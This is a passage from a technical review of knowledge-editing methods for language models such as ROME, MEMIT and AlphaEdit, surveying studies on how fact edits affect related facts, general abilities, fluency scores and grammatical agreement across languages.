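| 3 | 25.32 | -75.5 |
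| 4 | 27.28 | -75.4 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Correcting facts the model had learned wrongly also caused it, and across those edits the amount of distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

They found a milder version in Llama-3-8B. Using MEMIT, they made 36 edits to month arithmetic, so that eight months after January was August, July or June instead of September. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the more the model's score fell on a general reasoning test.

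However, a more distant false answer probably requires a larger edit vector. A large edit could independently distort the ring and harm reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show that the distortion causes the harm. Nishi and colleagues consider the link with distance compelling evidence of a causal connection, but not formal proof. They didn't test grammar.

### Small changes in low-variance directions

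Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that even small edits are risky because of the geometry of a model's internal states. They collect a layer's states on $n$ inputs and find the principal directions, along which the states vary most, next most and so on. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, the typical size of the signal along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit that changes the state by $c_k$ along that direction has a relative effect of

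$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A change of 0.1 is only 1% of a signal whose typical size is 10, but it is ten times a signal whose typical size is 0.01. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Some directions have very little variance.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation.
- The principal directions stay roughly the same during editing.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 57 million times the smallest in layer 5 and 128 million times the smallest in layer 30. A single edit often had an $R_k$ above 1 in many directions. The third assumption fails in long series of edits because the low-variance directions shift quickly, but Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the damage worse.

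The formula is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but its result matters only if the model uses those directions. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a signal millions of times weaker than the strongest one may be mostly rounding noise. Doubling that noise might not change any answer. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume these directions carry meaning, and that a large $R_k$ is a sign of risk rather than of failure.

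To link the geometry to behaviour, they correlated the median $R_k$ with performance at successive points in a series of edits. Here, reliability means giving the new answers, and locality means leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

| Method | Correlation with reliability | Correlation with locality |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | -0.86 | -0.91 |
| MEMIT | -0.96 | -0.73 |
| WISE | -0.77 | -0.49 |
| AlphaEdit | -0.20 | 0.03 |

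Distortion and damage are strongly correlated for ROME and MEMIT, but if both increase with the number of edits, they will correlate even if neither causes the other. For AlphaEdit, they show almost no relationship.

The argument also gives little reason to expect damage to subject-verb agreement in particular. Nearly every sentence has a singular or plural subject, so grammatical number probably corresponds to a direction with a lot of variation. Details of obscure facts are more likely to depend on the weak directions.

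### Which explanations need shared circuitry?

None of these explanations requires grammar and facts to use the same circuit, but some require them to have something else in common.

| Explanation | What agreement must have in common with the edited fact |
|---|---|
| Overlapping keys | active neurons in the edited layer |
| Inconsistent keys in ROME | almost nothing, because the update is so large |
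| Growing weights | only the residual stream |
| Representation shattering | a set of representations that the edit distorts |
| Low-variance directions | weak directions that agreement depends on |

Overlapping keys come closest to shared machinery, but even they don't require a shared mechanism. A neuron can be active during an agreement sentence without affecting the verb form. Ablating it would then leave agreement intact, so a circuit study could reasonably omit it. But if an edit changes that neuron's output weights, its activity adds part of the edit vector to the residual stream, which can affect the verb form.

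The explanations also predict different patterns of damage. If overlap is responsible, harm should begin with the first edit and be greatest in sentences whose keys resemble the edited subject's. If oversized weights are responsible, agreement should survive the first edits, then fail along with arithmetic, factual recall and everything else that depends on the residual stream.

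## What do fact edits do to other facts and to general abilities?

Experiments have found that edits damage related facts early on, as expected if the facts' keys overlap, and that the model collapses later, as expected if its weights grow too large. The amount of harm differs greatly between one ordinary edit, one edit that goes wrong, and a series of thousands of edits.

### Facts about similar subjects

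The usual test of specificity comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. It also includes prompts about similar subjects for whom the old answer is true, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

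This test was too easy, because the prompt about Montesquieu doesn't mention Darrieux. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder version, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement first: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often models preferred the right answer after a single edit.

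| Model | Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning one layer | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | none | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning one layer | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because any model tends to repeat a word it has just read, so the fair comparison is between edited and unedited models on the same test. ROME lowered GPT-J's score by 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+, while MEMIT lowered it by 1 point on CounterFact and 23 on CounterFact+.

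The arithmetic of the ROME update may explain this. A prompt about Montesquieu alone receives only a small part of the edit, but when the prompt also contains "Darrieux", the edit applies in full at that name, and attention can carry "English" forward to the last word. The model may still hold the fact about Montesquieu but fail to produce it in that context. This is still a practical problem, because people would expect the edit to matter in texts that mention the edited subject.

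CounterFact has another weakness, which is that it compares only two words. After ROME moved the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 Medium, mentioning the Louvre also raised the score of "Vatican", and a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would miss that. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the change in the model's whole prediction with the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

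Here $P(w)$ and $P^*(w)$ are the probabilities of word $w$ before and after the edit. In GPT-J, this divergence was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact after ROME edits, and more than ten times as large after MEMIT edits.

### Facts about the same subject

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of answer should change:

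- Carminowe's sibling is now Prince.
- The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe.
- "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same new sibling as "Prince".

Two kinds should stay the same. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling, and his mother is still his mother.

The benchmark's three sets contain 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three sets. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

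| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Logical consequences | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer, reached through the subject | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts reached through another description of the subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

The first row is the most direct evidence of damage. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so one successful edit made it lose more than 60% of the other facts tested about the same subject. This fits the overlap explanation, because questions about Prince's mother and his siblings share a subject.

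Larger models did better, but average scores across all models and methods were only 38% to 66%. Edits usually carried over to other names for the subject. The logical consequences of an edit were especially difficult for well-known subjects. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME in the same model.

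These results are from 2023, and the models are now old. RippleEdits also doesn't test distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

### Does an edit change a fact or a word association?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that editing fails for a more basic reason. They edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine recent methods. After the Darrieux edit, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed such negated prompts on all four datasets. Performance also dropped significantly when the models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

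Even when the researchers edited the models using the statement that her language is *not* English, the models tended to answer "English". Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an input makes a network give a chosen output. An editing method searches for the smallest change that produces "English", and the search does not penalise "English" where it would be wrong. The edit may therefore link "Darrieux" to "English" without representing the meaning of the sentence.

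For methods like ROME, this failure is easy to explain. The two prompts are identical up to "Darrieux", and the model reads from left to right, so the edit adds the same vector at that word in both. Only later processing can take "not" into account. But the same is true of facts learned in training, and unedited models can also mishandle negation. The result therefore counts against editing only to the extent that models handle "not" better for facts learned in training.

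Edits can also fail in models that reason before answering. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and settled on Clovis I, which is also wrong. On this model, single edits with ROME produced the new answer in 36% of cases, compared with about 80% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

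### When one edit ruins a model

All of these tests concern edits that leave the model usable. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that some edits make a model unusable. When they used ROME to insert into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model began to produce meaningless text.

They then made each CounterFact edit separately, starting from a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity rose above 1,000. With ROME, 77 edits made GPT-2 XL collapse, 85 did so in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B, less than 0.4% of the edits in each model. After the worst edit, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 78% to 51% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing would score about 50%, and from 68% to 0.1% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

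Specificity tests check only a few unrelated answers, so they can miss even severe damage to the rest of the model. After one edit changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL passed the specificity test, although its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was close to chance. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, failed the test but hardly changed perplexity or the PIQA score.

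Most of these collapses come from the inconsistent keys in ROME's code, so they don't show what a correctly computed edit does. But a single edit can also ruin a model without that error. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a single edit to knowledge neurons brought LLaMA-1 7B's scores close to zero on all eight tasks they tried, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

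An ordinary edit does much less damage. In one example from Yang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 37.25 both before and after a ROME edit. Studies disagree, however, about how much a single edit affects unrelated facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the side effects of single edits as minor, but Ren and colleagues found that one ROME edit reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions outside the edit from 11.7% to 6.0%. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement, since an edit should reduce accuracy far more on questions about the edited subject than on questions about unrelated subjects.

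### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

Gu and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 repeatedly. Scores on the eight tasks fluctuated but tended to fall as ROME edits accumulated, and larger batches of MEND or MEMIT edits usually did more harm. They published most of these losses as curves without exact values, but they measured the changes in the weights more precisely. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits, 73% had.

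Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied longer series of edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They inserted CounterFact statements one at a time, up to 1,000 with ROME and 2,000 with MEMIT. Every few edits, they tested the model on four short language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, with 200 examples each. They also checked whether it still gave the answers inserted by earlier edits.

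As ROME edits accumulated, the models at first slowly lost earlier edits and task performance. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the series, they abruptly lost nearly everything. The edited facts all had different subjects, so the loss of earlier edits shows that the damage extends well beyond the subject of each new edit. But facts inserted by editing may be more fragile than facts learned in training.

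The abrupt failure with ROME came from single "disabling" edits, which ruined the model even when Gupta and colleagues applied them to an unedited model. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, so they were probably further cases of inconsistent keys. The MEMIT results are more informative. GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, but the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when applied to an unedited model, so the damage must have accumulated. Before that point, GPT-J kept its performance on the four tasks, while GPT-2 XL had already lost its ability to detect paraphrases.

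Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from ZsRE, a standard set of questions and answers. Their table shows how often the model gave the new answers and how often it correctly answered questions outside the edits.

| Edits | ROME: new answers | ROME: other questions | MEMIT: new answers | MEMIT: other questions | AlphaEdit: new answers | AlphaEdit: other questions |
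|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% | 79% | 10% | 83% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 6% | 74% | 9% | 83% | 13% |
| 50 | 2% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 83% | 11% |
| 500 | 2% | 0% | 71% | 11% | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 10% |

With MEMIT, the collapse comes with almost no warning. The number of safe edits also varies. In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits to Llama-2-7B with hardly any loss, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed within 50. AlphaEdit's resilience also depends on the model, since Ren and colleagues saw it drop to almost zero in long series of edits on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

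*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B kept their abilities in arithmetic, inference and sentiment analysis with 10,000 simultaneous edits. But the method doesn't change the model's weights. A small added network replaces the model's internal representation of a name, and only when that name is on the list of edits. Most arithmetic problems don't mention such names, so the original model answers them. The result is useful for engineering, but it doesn't show that 10,000 new facts can be written into a model's weights without damaging its other abilities.

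### More realistic tests

Many reports of successful editing also relied on lenient scoring. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts "Coppola", even if the model got the first name wrong. The tester also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides anything false that would follow.

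In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues removed this help. They built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question sets, had the models generate free-form answers, and used another language model to judge them. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had previously got wrong, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the model kept generating text after the right answer and added false information. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success was about 10%.

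These figures measure whether edits work, not how much else they damage. But teacher forcing can inflate specificity scores in the same way, because it corrects the model's mistakes on unrelated questions while the model is answering.

Ren and colleagues also used free answers, and compared editing with retrieval. Their retrieval method, SCR, keeps new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full series of ZsRE edits:

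| Method | New answer | New answer after rewording | Other questions | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

Retrieval had a higher average over these four scores than every weight-editing method in every model tested. Its largest advantage was in drawing consequences, where the edits in RippleEdits had also failed. But Qwen3-14B gave the new answer in 68% of cases after a single edit with ROME, compared with 49% with retrieval. Retrieval also makes answers slower, and the text it adds to the prompt can mislead the model. On another dataset, retrieval reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on other questions from 29.7% to 11.6%. Unlike damage to the weights, that effect disappears when the text is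 no longer in the prompt.

### Nearby facts, distant facts and reasoning

Nearby facts are the first to suffer, since a single successful edit can disrupt most of what a model knows about the same subject. The order of later losses is harder to establish, because few studies test recall and reasoning on the same edited model. Yang and colleagues' 2024 study did, after 107 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B:

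| Test | Chance | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25% | 57.1% | 56.6% | 47.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0% | 68.1% | 67.3% | 49.2% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 0% | 18.6% | 17.3% | 1.2% |

They concluded that ROME and MEMIT preserved the model's abilities on ordinary edits. That is fair for ROME, but MEMIT removed 94% of the model's correct answers to the factual questions in Natural Questions, compared with only about 30% of its advantage over chance on the other three tests, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The format could explain part of the difference, because the model must write an answer in Natural Questions but only has to choose between options in PIQA and HellaSwag. But LAMBADA also requires the model to produce a word, and the loss there was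 much smaller. LAMBADA's passages provide the information, whereas Natural Questions requires the model to recall it.

AlphaEdit shows a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which kept its mathematical reasoning after 100 edits but lost facts that the edits weren't meant to change. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks went from 53.5% to 53.1%, while its accuracy on ZsRE questions outside the edits fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The ZsRE comparison rests on few correct answers, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

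With ROME, the same model's mathematics score fell only to 50.7% after 10 edits, but it was zero after 100. By then its accuracy on the edited facts and on other questions was also close to zero, so we can't tell from the scores after 100 edits which ability was more fragile.

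## Do fact edits make a model's language less fluent or less grammatical?

After enough edits, a model can no longer answer questions or solve problems, and its writing usually fails too. It is harder to tell whether an edited model that still works has become worse at language, because editing papers rarely test grammar. Most report a "fluency" score that only measures repetition.

### The fluency score

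Meng and colleagues introduced this score along with ROME. The edited model continues a prompt about the edited subject, and the score is a weighted average of two entropies, one for two-word sequences and one for three-word sequences:

$$F = w_2 H_2 + w_3 H_3, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{g} f_n(g)\,\log_2 f_n(g)$$

Here $f_n(g)$ is the share of the text's $n$-word sequences that are $g$. The usual weights are 1/3 for $w_2$ and 2/3 for $w_3$. The table shows the results for four ten-word texts.

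| Text | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dutch language" five times | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The authors near the taxi drivers are waiting for lunch | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| The authors near the taxi drivers is waiting for lunch | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| Lunch are the near waiting drivers authors for taxi the | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

The repetitive text has a low score because it contains only two different pairs of words. The other three texts all have the same score because none of them repeats a sequence. In a longer text, writing "is" instead of "are" could raise the score slightly by breaking up a repeated sequence or lower it slightly by creating one.

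A score of $F$ means the text is about as varied as one with $2^F$ equally common sequences. Longer texts can contain more distinct sequences, so scores are only comparable between texts of similar length.

### Perplexity and CoLA

A wrong verb form barely changes perplexity, and a small rise after an edit could come from lost facts as easily as from lost grammar. Researchers usually compute perplexity on text that people wrote, so it doesn't show whether the model would repeat itself in its own writing.

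CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is closer to a grammar test. It consists of sentences from linguistics publications, and the model judges whether each one is acceptable. Agreement errors are one of many kinds of mistake in it, so a model could get worse at agreement without losing many points.

The CoLA score also depends on whether the model follows the prompt. A model that still assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the authors" will fail CoLA if it can no longer process the question correctly or answers with something other than the expected word. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the researcher compares the probabilities of two sentences, which requires no prompt.

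A model's tendency to favour one answer also affects its score. Gupta and colleagues tested edited models on 200 CoLA sentences, half of them acceptable, and reported F1, which combines precision and recall. In its basic form, F1 on such a set is 0.67 for a model that calls every sentence acceptable and 0 for one that calls every sentence unacceptable, although neither model can tell the sentences apart.

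### Repetition after 1,000 edits

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted repeated sequences of one to four words in outputs of up to 50 tokens. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, a model given the prompt "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language" wrote "Dutch language" over and over (a count of 183). Given "The capital of Second Spanish Republic is", it named Paris and then repeated a sentence about the capital of the Kingdom of France (a count of 117).

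The second output is false and repetitive, but its sentences are grammatical. In another example, the model referred to Angela Merkel as "he". That may be an agreement error, but a repetition count can't detect it. Without the unedited model's output, we also can't know whether the edits caused it.

Park and colleagues chose these examples because they were extreme. The table shows average repetition after 1,000 edits, along with scores on TriviaQA (factual recall), CommonsenseQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). EMMET is a successor to MEMIT, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

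| Model | Method | Repetition | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 11.1 | 63.9% | 74.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 13.1 | 57.1% | 73.5% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | EMMET | 29.3 | 21.0% | 0.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FT-M | 128.9 | 6.6% | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | 6.3 | 62.5% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
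| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 6.1 | 52.7% | 66.3% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | EMMET | 6.4 | 19.6% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | FT-M | 8.5 | 32.7% | 71.4% | 53.4% |

With MEMIT, repetition hardly changed in either model, but factual recall fell by 7 to 10 points, more than the other two scores did. With EMMET, Mistral became no more repetitive, but it lost about two-thirds of its factual recall and scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tests. A model can therefore be severely damaged and still have a normal repetition score.

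Llama's results with EMMET also show how much a score can depend on following the prompt. Guessing among CommonsenseQA's five options would give 20%, but the model scored 0.9%, so it must have mostly failed to give a valid answer. We can't learn much from that score about how much common sense the model had left, and we couldn't learn much about its grammar from a CoLA score far below chance.

### Repetition after 2,000 edits

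In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in sequence and reported the entropy-based fluency score. The table also gives their scores for consistency and specificity. Consistency measures how closely the model's wording resembles real texts about things that have the property the edit assigns. Specificity here compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

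| Model | Method | Fluency | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 6.35 | 24.1 | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | fine-tuning | 2.34 | 8.8 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 4.49 | 3.3 | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 4.37 | 6.6 | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 6.22 | 32.4 | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | none | 6.22 | 29.7 | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 5.89 | 3.2 | 52.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 5.46 | 34.9 | 63.6% |

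In Llama 3, MEMIT reduced the variety of the output from the equivalent of about 82 equally common sequences to about 21, and fine-tuning reduced it to about 5. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 kept nearly all of its fluency but lost more than half of its advantage over chance on similar subjects. Edits can therefore damage a model's knowledge of other facts well before the model starts to repeat itself.

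The GPT-J results show the weakness of the fluency score. GPT-J scored higher on fluency after ROME than after MEMIT, but its consistency was 3.2 after ROME, compared with 34.9 after MEMIT. It also preferred the new answers at a rate close to chance after ROME (57.5%), while almost all of MEMIT's edits worked (98.6%). After ROME, the model was probably producing varied nonsense, which scores well on fluency for the same reason as the scrambled sentence about lunch.

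### Masked diffusion models

All of these models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They inserted up to 2,000 facts at once and measured fluency on 100 continuations of 64 tokens. They avoided perplexity because the probability of a text in these models can only be estimated, and the estimates are too noisy to show small differences.

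| Model | Edits | Average of six general tests | Fluency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0 | 76.3% | 5.37 | 17.7% |
| LLaDA | 2,000 | 76.8% | 5.49 | 17.4% |
| Dream | 0 | 70.5% | 4.43 | 17.4% |
| Dream | 2,000 | 72.0% | 4.64 | 27.9% |

LLaDA's scores all stayed close to their original values. Dream showed no clear decline either, but its output was already repetitive before editing, with about half the variety of LLaDA's. The specificity scores are low because the models had to write the right answer themselves, which they rarely did even before editing. Dream's specificity rose by more than 10 points, perhaps because the edits made it more likely to answer this kind of prompt with a name.

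Park and Jo calculated one update for all 2,000 facts together, while Fang and colleagues edited in sequence, which lets errors and oversized weights build up. The results therefore don't show that diffusion models are unusually robust. A fair comparison would edit both kinds of model in both ways.

The edits also failed in a way that the fluency score can't detect. LLaDA gave the new answer in 92% of cases when it was one token long, but in only 27% when it was four tokens long. For Llama 3, the matched left-to-right model, the rate fell only from 98% to 89%. In 60% to 74% of LLaDA's failures on answers of two to four tokens, at least one token was right and in the right place. For example, an edit meant to produce "Inter Miami" might produce "Inter" followed by the wrong word.

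Park and Jo traced this to how the edit was optimised. The method searched for a change that would produce the whole answer from blanks, but during writing the model also has to complete partly filled answers. Including these in the search raised success on four-token answers to 73%. The original problem was therefore this mismatch rather than general damage to the model's language.

### CoLA scores after edits

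Researchers usually include CoLA in a wider set of tests of general ability. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-J on CoLA and three other tasks as ROME edits accumulated. Performance on all four declined gradually and then collapsed at the same point, so there is no sign that grammar judgements fail earlier than other abilities.

Park and Jo report exact scores for CoLA, as well as for MMLU and NLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another). They tested six versions of each model, each with 200 edits. The versions differed in the length of the new answers and in whether the edits included partly filled answers.

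| Model | Version | CoLA | MMLU | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | unedited | 78% | 59% | 80% |
| LLaDA | edited | 77–79% | 58–59% | 80–81% |
| Dream | unedited | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| Dream | edited | 74–78% | 66–68% | 62–72% |

LLaDA's scores barely changed. Dream's CoLA score rose in all six versions, by 3 to 7 points. Edits about unrelated facts are unlikely to have taught Dream grammar. More plausibly, they changed how readily it labels sentences acceptable. If so, a drop of the same size in another study wouldn't be good evidence of grammatical damage.

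With the method from *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Qwen3-8B's CoLA accuracy held steady between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) had concluded that most methods preserve general abilities only for a few dozen edits. The two results are compatible because the newer method prevents the weights from growing much.

In the two studies that give exact figures, CoLA scores stayed roughly steady or rose, whereas factual recall often declines while a model is still usable. This is consistent with ordinary edits damaging facts more than grammar. But CoLA is a coarse test, and a model could become somewhat less accurate on grammatical agreement without a visible change in its score.

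### The missing agreement test

No published study appears to have measured grammatical agreement, with BLiMP or any similar test, before and after edits to facts. Niu and colleagues used BLiMP sentences, but they were changing agreement on purpose. The side effects of fact edits on grammar are therefore largely unknown, except where they are severe enough to show up in broader measures.

Suitable tests exist, so a lack of them doesn't explain the gap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, collected English BLiMP scores from 25 papers and accuracy scores on various grammatical phenomena in 113 languages. Most of the multilingual data is recent, and more than three-quarters of the scores for agreement and related phenomena came from a single study.

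Researchers already use BLiMP to measure interventions other than fact edits. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the activations of several attention heads in Pythia 1B and reran the benchmark. Accuracy improved on sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, such as "the book that Mary read". It also improved on subject-verb agreement, but only where a phrase or clause containing another noun came between the subject and the verb.

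The same breakdown would be useful for fact edits, because an average over all 67 sets could hide damage to the harder agreement sentences. Some sets would be less informative, because an edit can do little to lower a score that is already near chance. All the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested in 2019 scored at or near chance on one group of rules, about which phrases a question can refer to.

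BLiMP alone wouldn't be enough, though, because its templates are unlikely to mention the particular actress or city whose facts were edited. ROME's update formula implies that an edit should have its largest effect on text that mentions the edited subject. A better test of an edit to Danielle Darrieux's native language would include pairs such as "The films of Danielle Darrieux are old" and "The films of Danielle Darrieux is old". If the model got worse only on those pairs, the edit would have caused local grammatical damage that a general benchmark would miss.

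### Languages with more inflection

English verbs have few forms, so fact edits may be less likely to cause grammatical errors in English. In many other languages, nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings, and an edited model could state the right fact with the wrong ending.

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) edited facts in eight languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They used machine translations of about 550 edits from each of two datasets. They counted an answer as exact if it contained the expected text, and as close if its spelling was more than 80% similar to that text. The table shows how often CounterFact edits worked when they edited and tested the model in the same language.

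| Language | ROME: exact | ROME: exact or close | MEMIT: exact | MEMIT: exact or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83% | 96% | 73% | 83% |
| Hindi | 2% | 2% | 45% | 60% |
| Tamil | 12% | 15% | 48% | 59% |
| Kannada | 21% | 26% | 14% | 18% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that ROME and MEMIT have trouble with languages with rich systems of word endings. But they also point to a shortage of training data, and each of the three Indian languages had its own model, so the effect of word endings can't be separated from the effects of training data and model. A purely grammatical explanation is unlikely because, with ROME, the same model gave the new answer in Hindi in 56% of cases after an edit in English but only 2% after an edit in Hindi.

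The close answers could include right names with wrong endings, or they could be spelling variants. The expected answers were machine translations, so some of them may have been in the wrong form for the sentence. Banerjee and colleagues list morphological errors among the problems they encountered, such as confusion between the German articles "der", "die" and "das". They don't report how common these errors were or whether they became more common after editing.

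*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) studies how edits made in English carry over to other languages. After edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the new answer to the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. With ROME, Chinese had the lowest rate, at 34%. Chinese has very little inflection, so difficulty with word endings can't be the main reason edits fail to transfer.

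Part of the reason is the overlap $p$ between keys, which determines how much of a ROME edit another input receives. Verma and colleagues calculated the overlap between a subject's key in English and its key in each other language. At the layer they edited with ROME, it averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. A Hindi sentence about the edited person therefore receives only about 3% of an English edit, and even that part mostly points in a different direction from the change an edit in Hindi would make.

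If an English edit barely affects Hindi text about the same person, it probably does little to grammatical agreement in Hindi, at least while the edited weights stay close to their normal size. Verma and colleagues didn't test this. Editing directly in Hindi is riskier, and so is trying to make English edits transfer better. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to represent the two languages more similarly, the overlap for Hindi rose from 0.03 to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME edits in Hindi stayed at about 50%, and accuracy on a multilingual inference test fell by 4 to 8 points across the languages.

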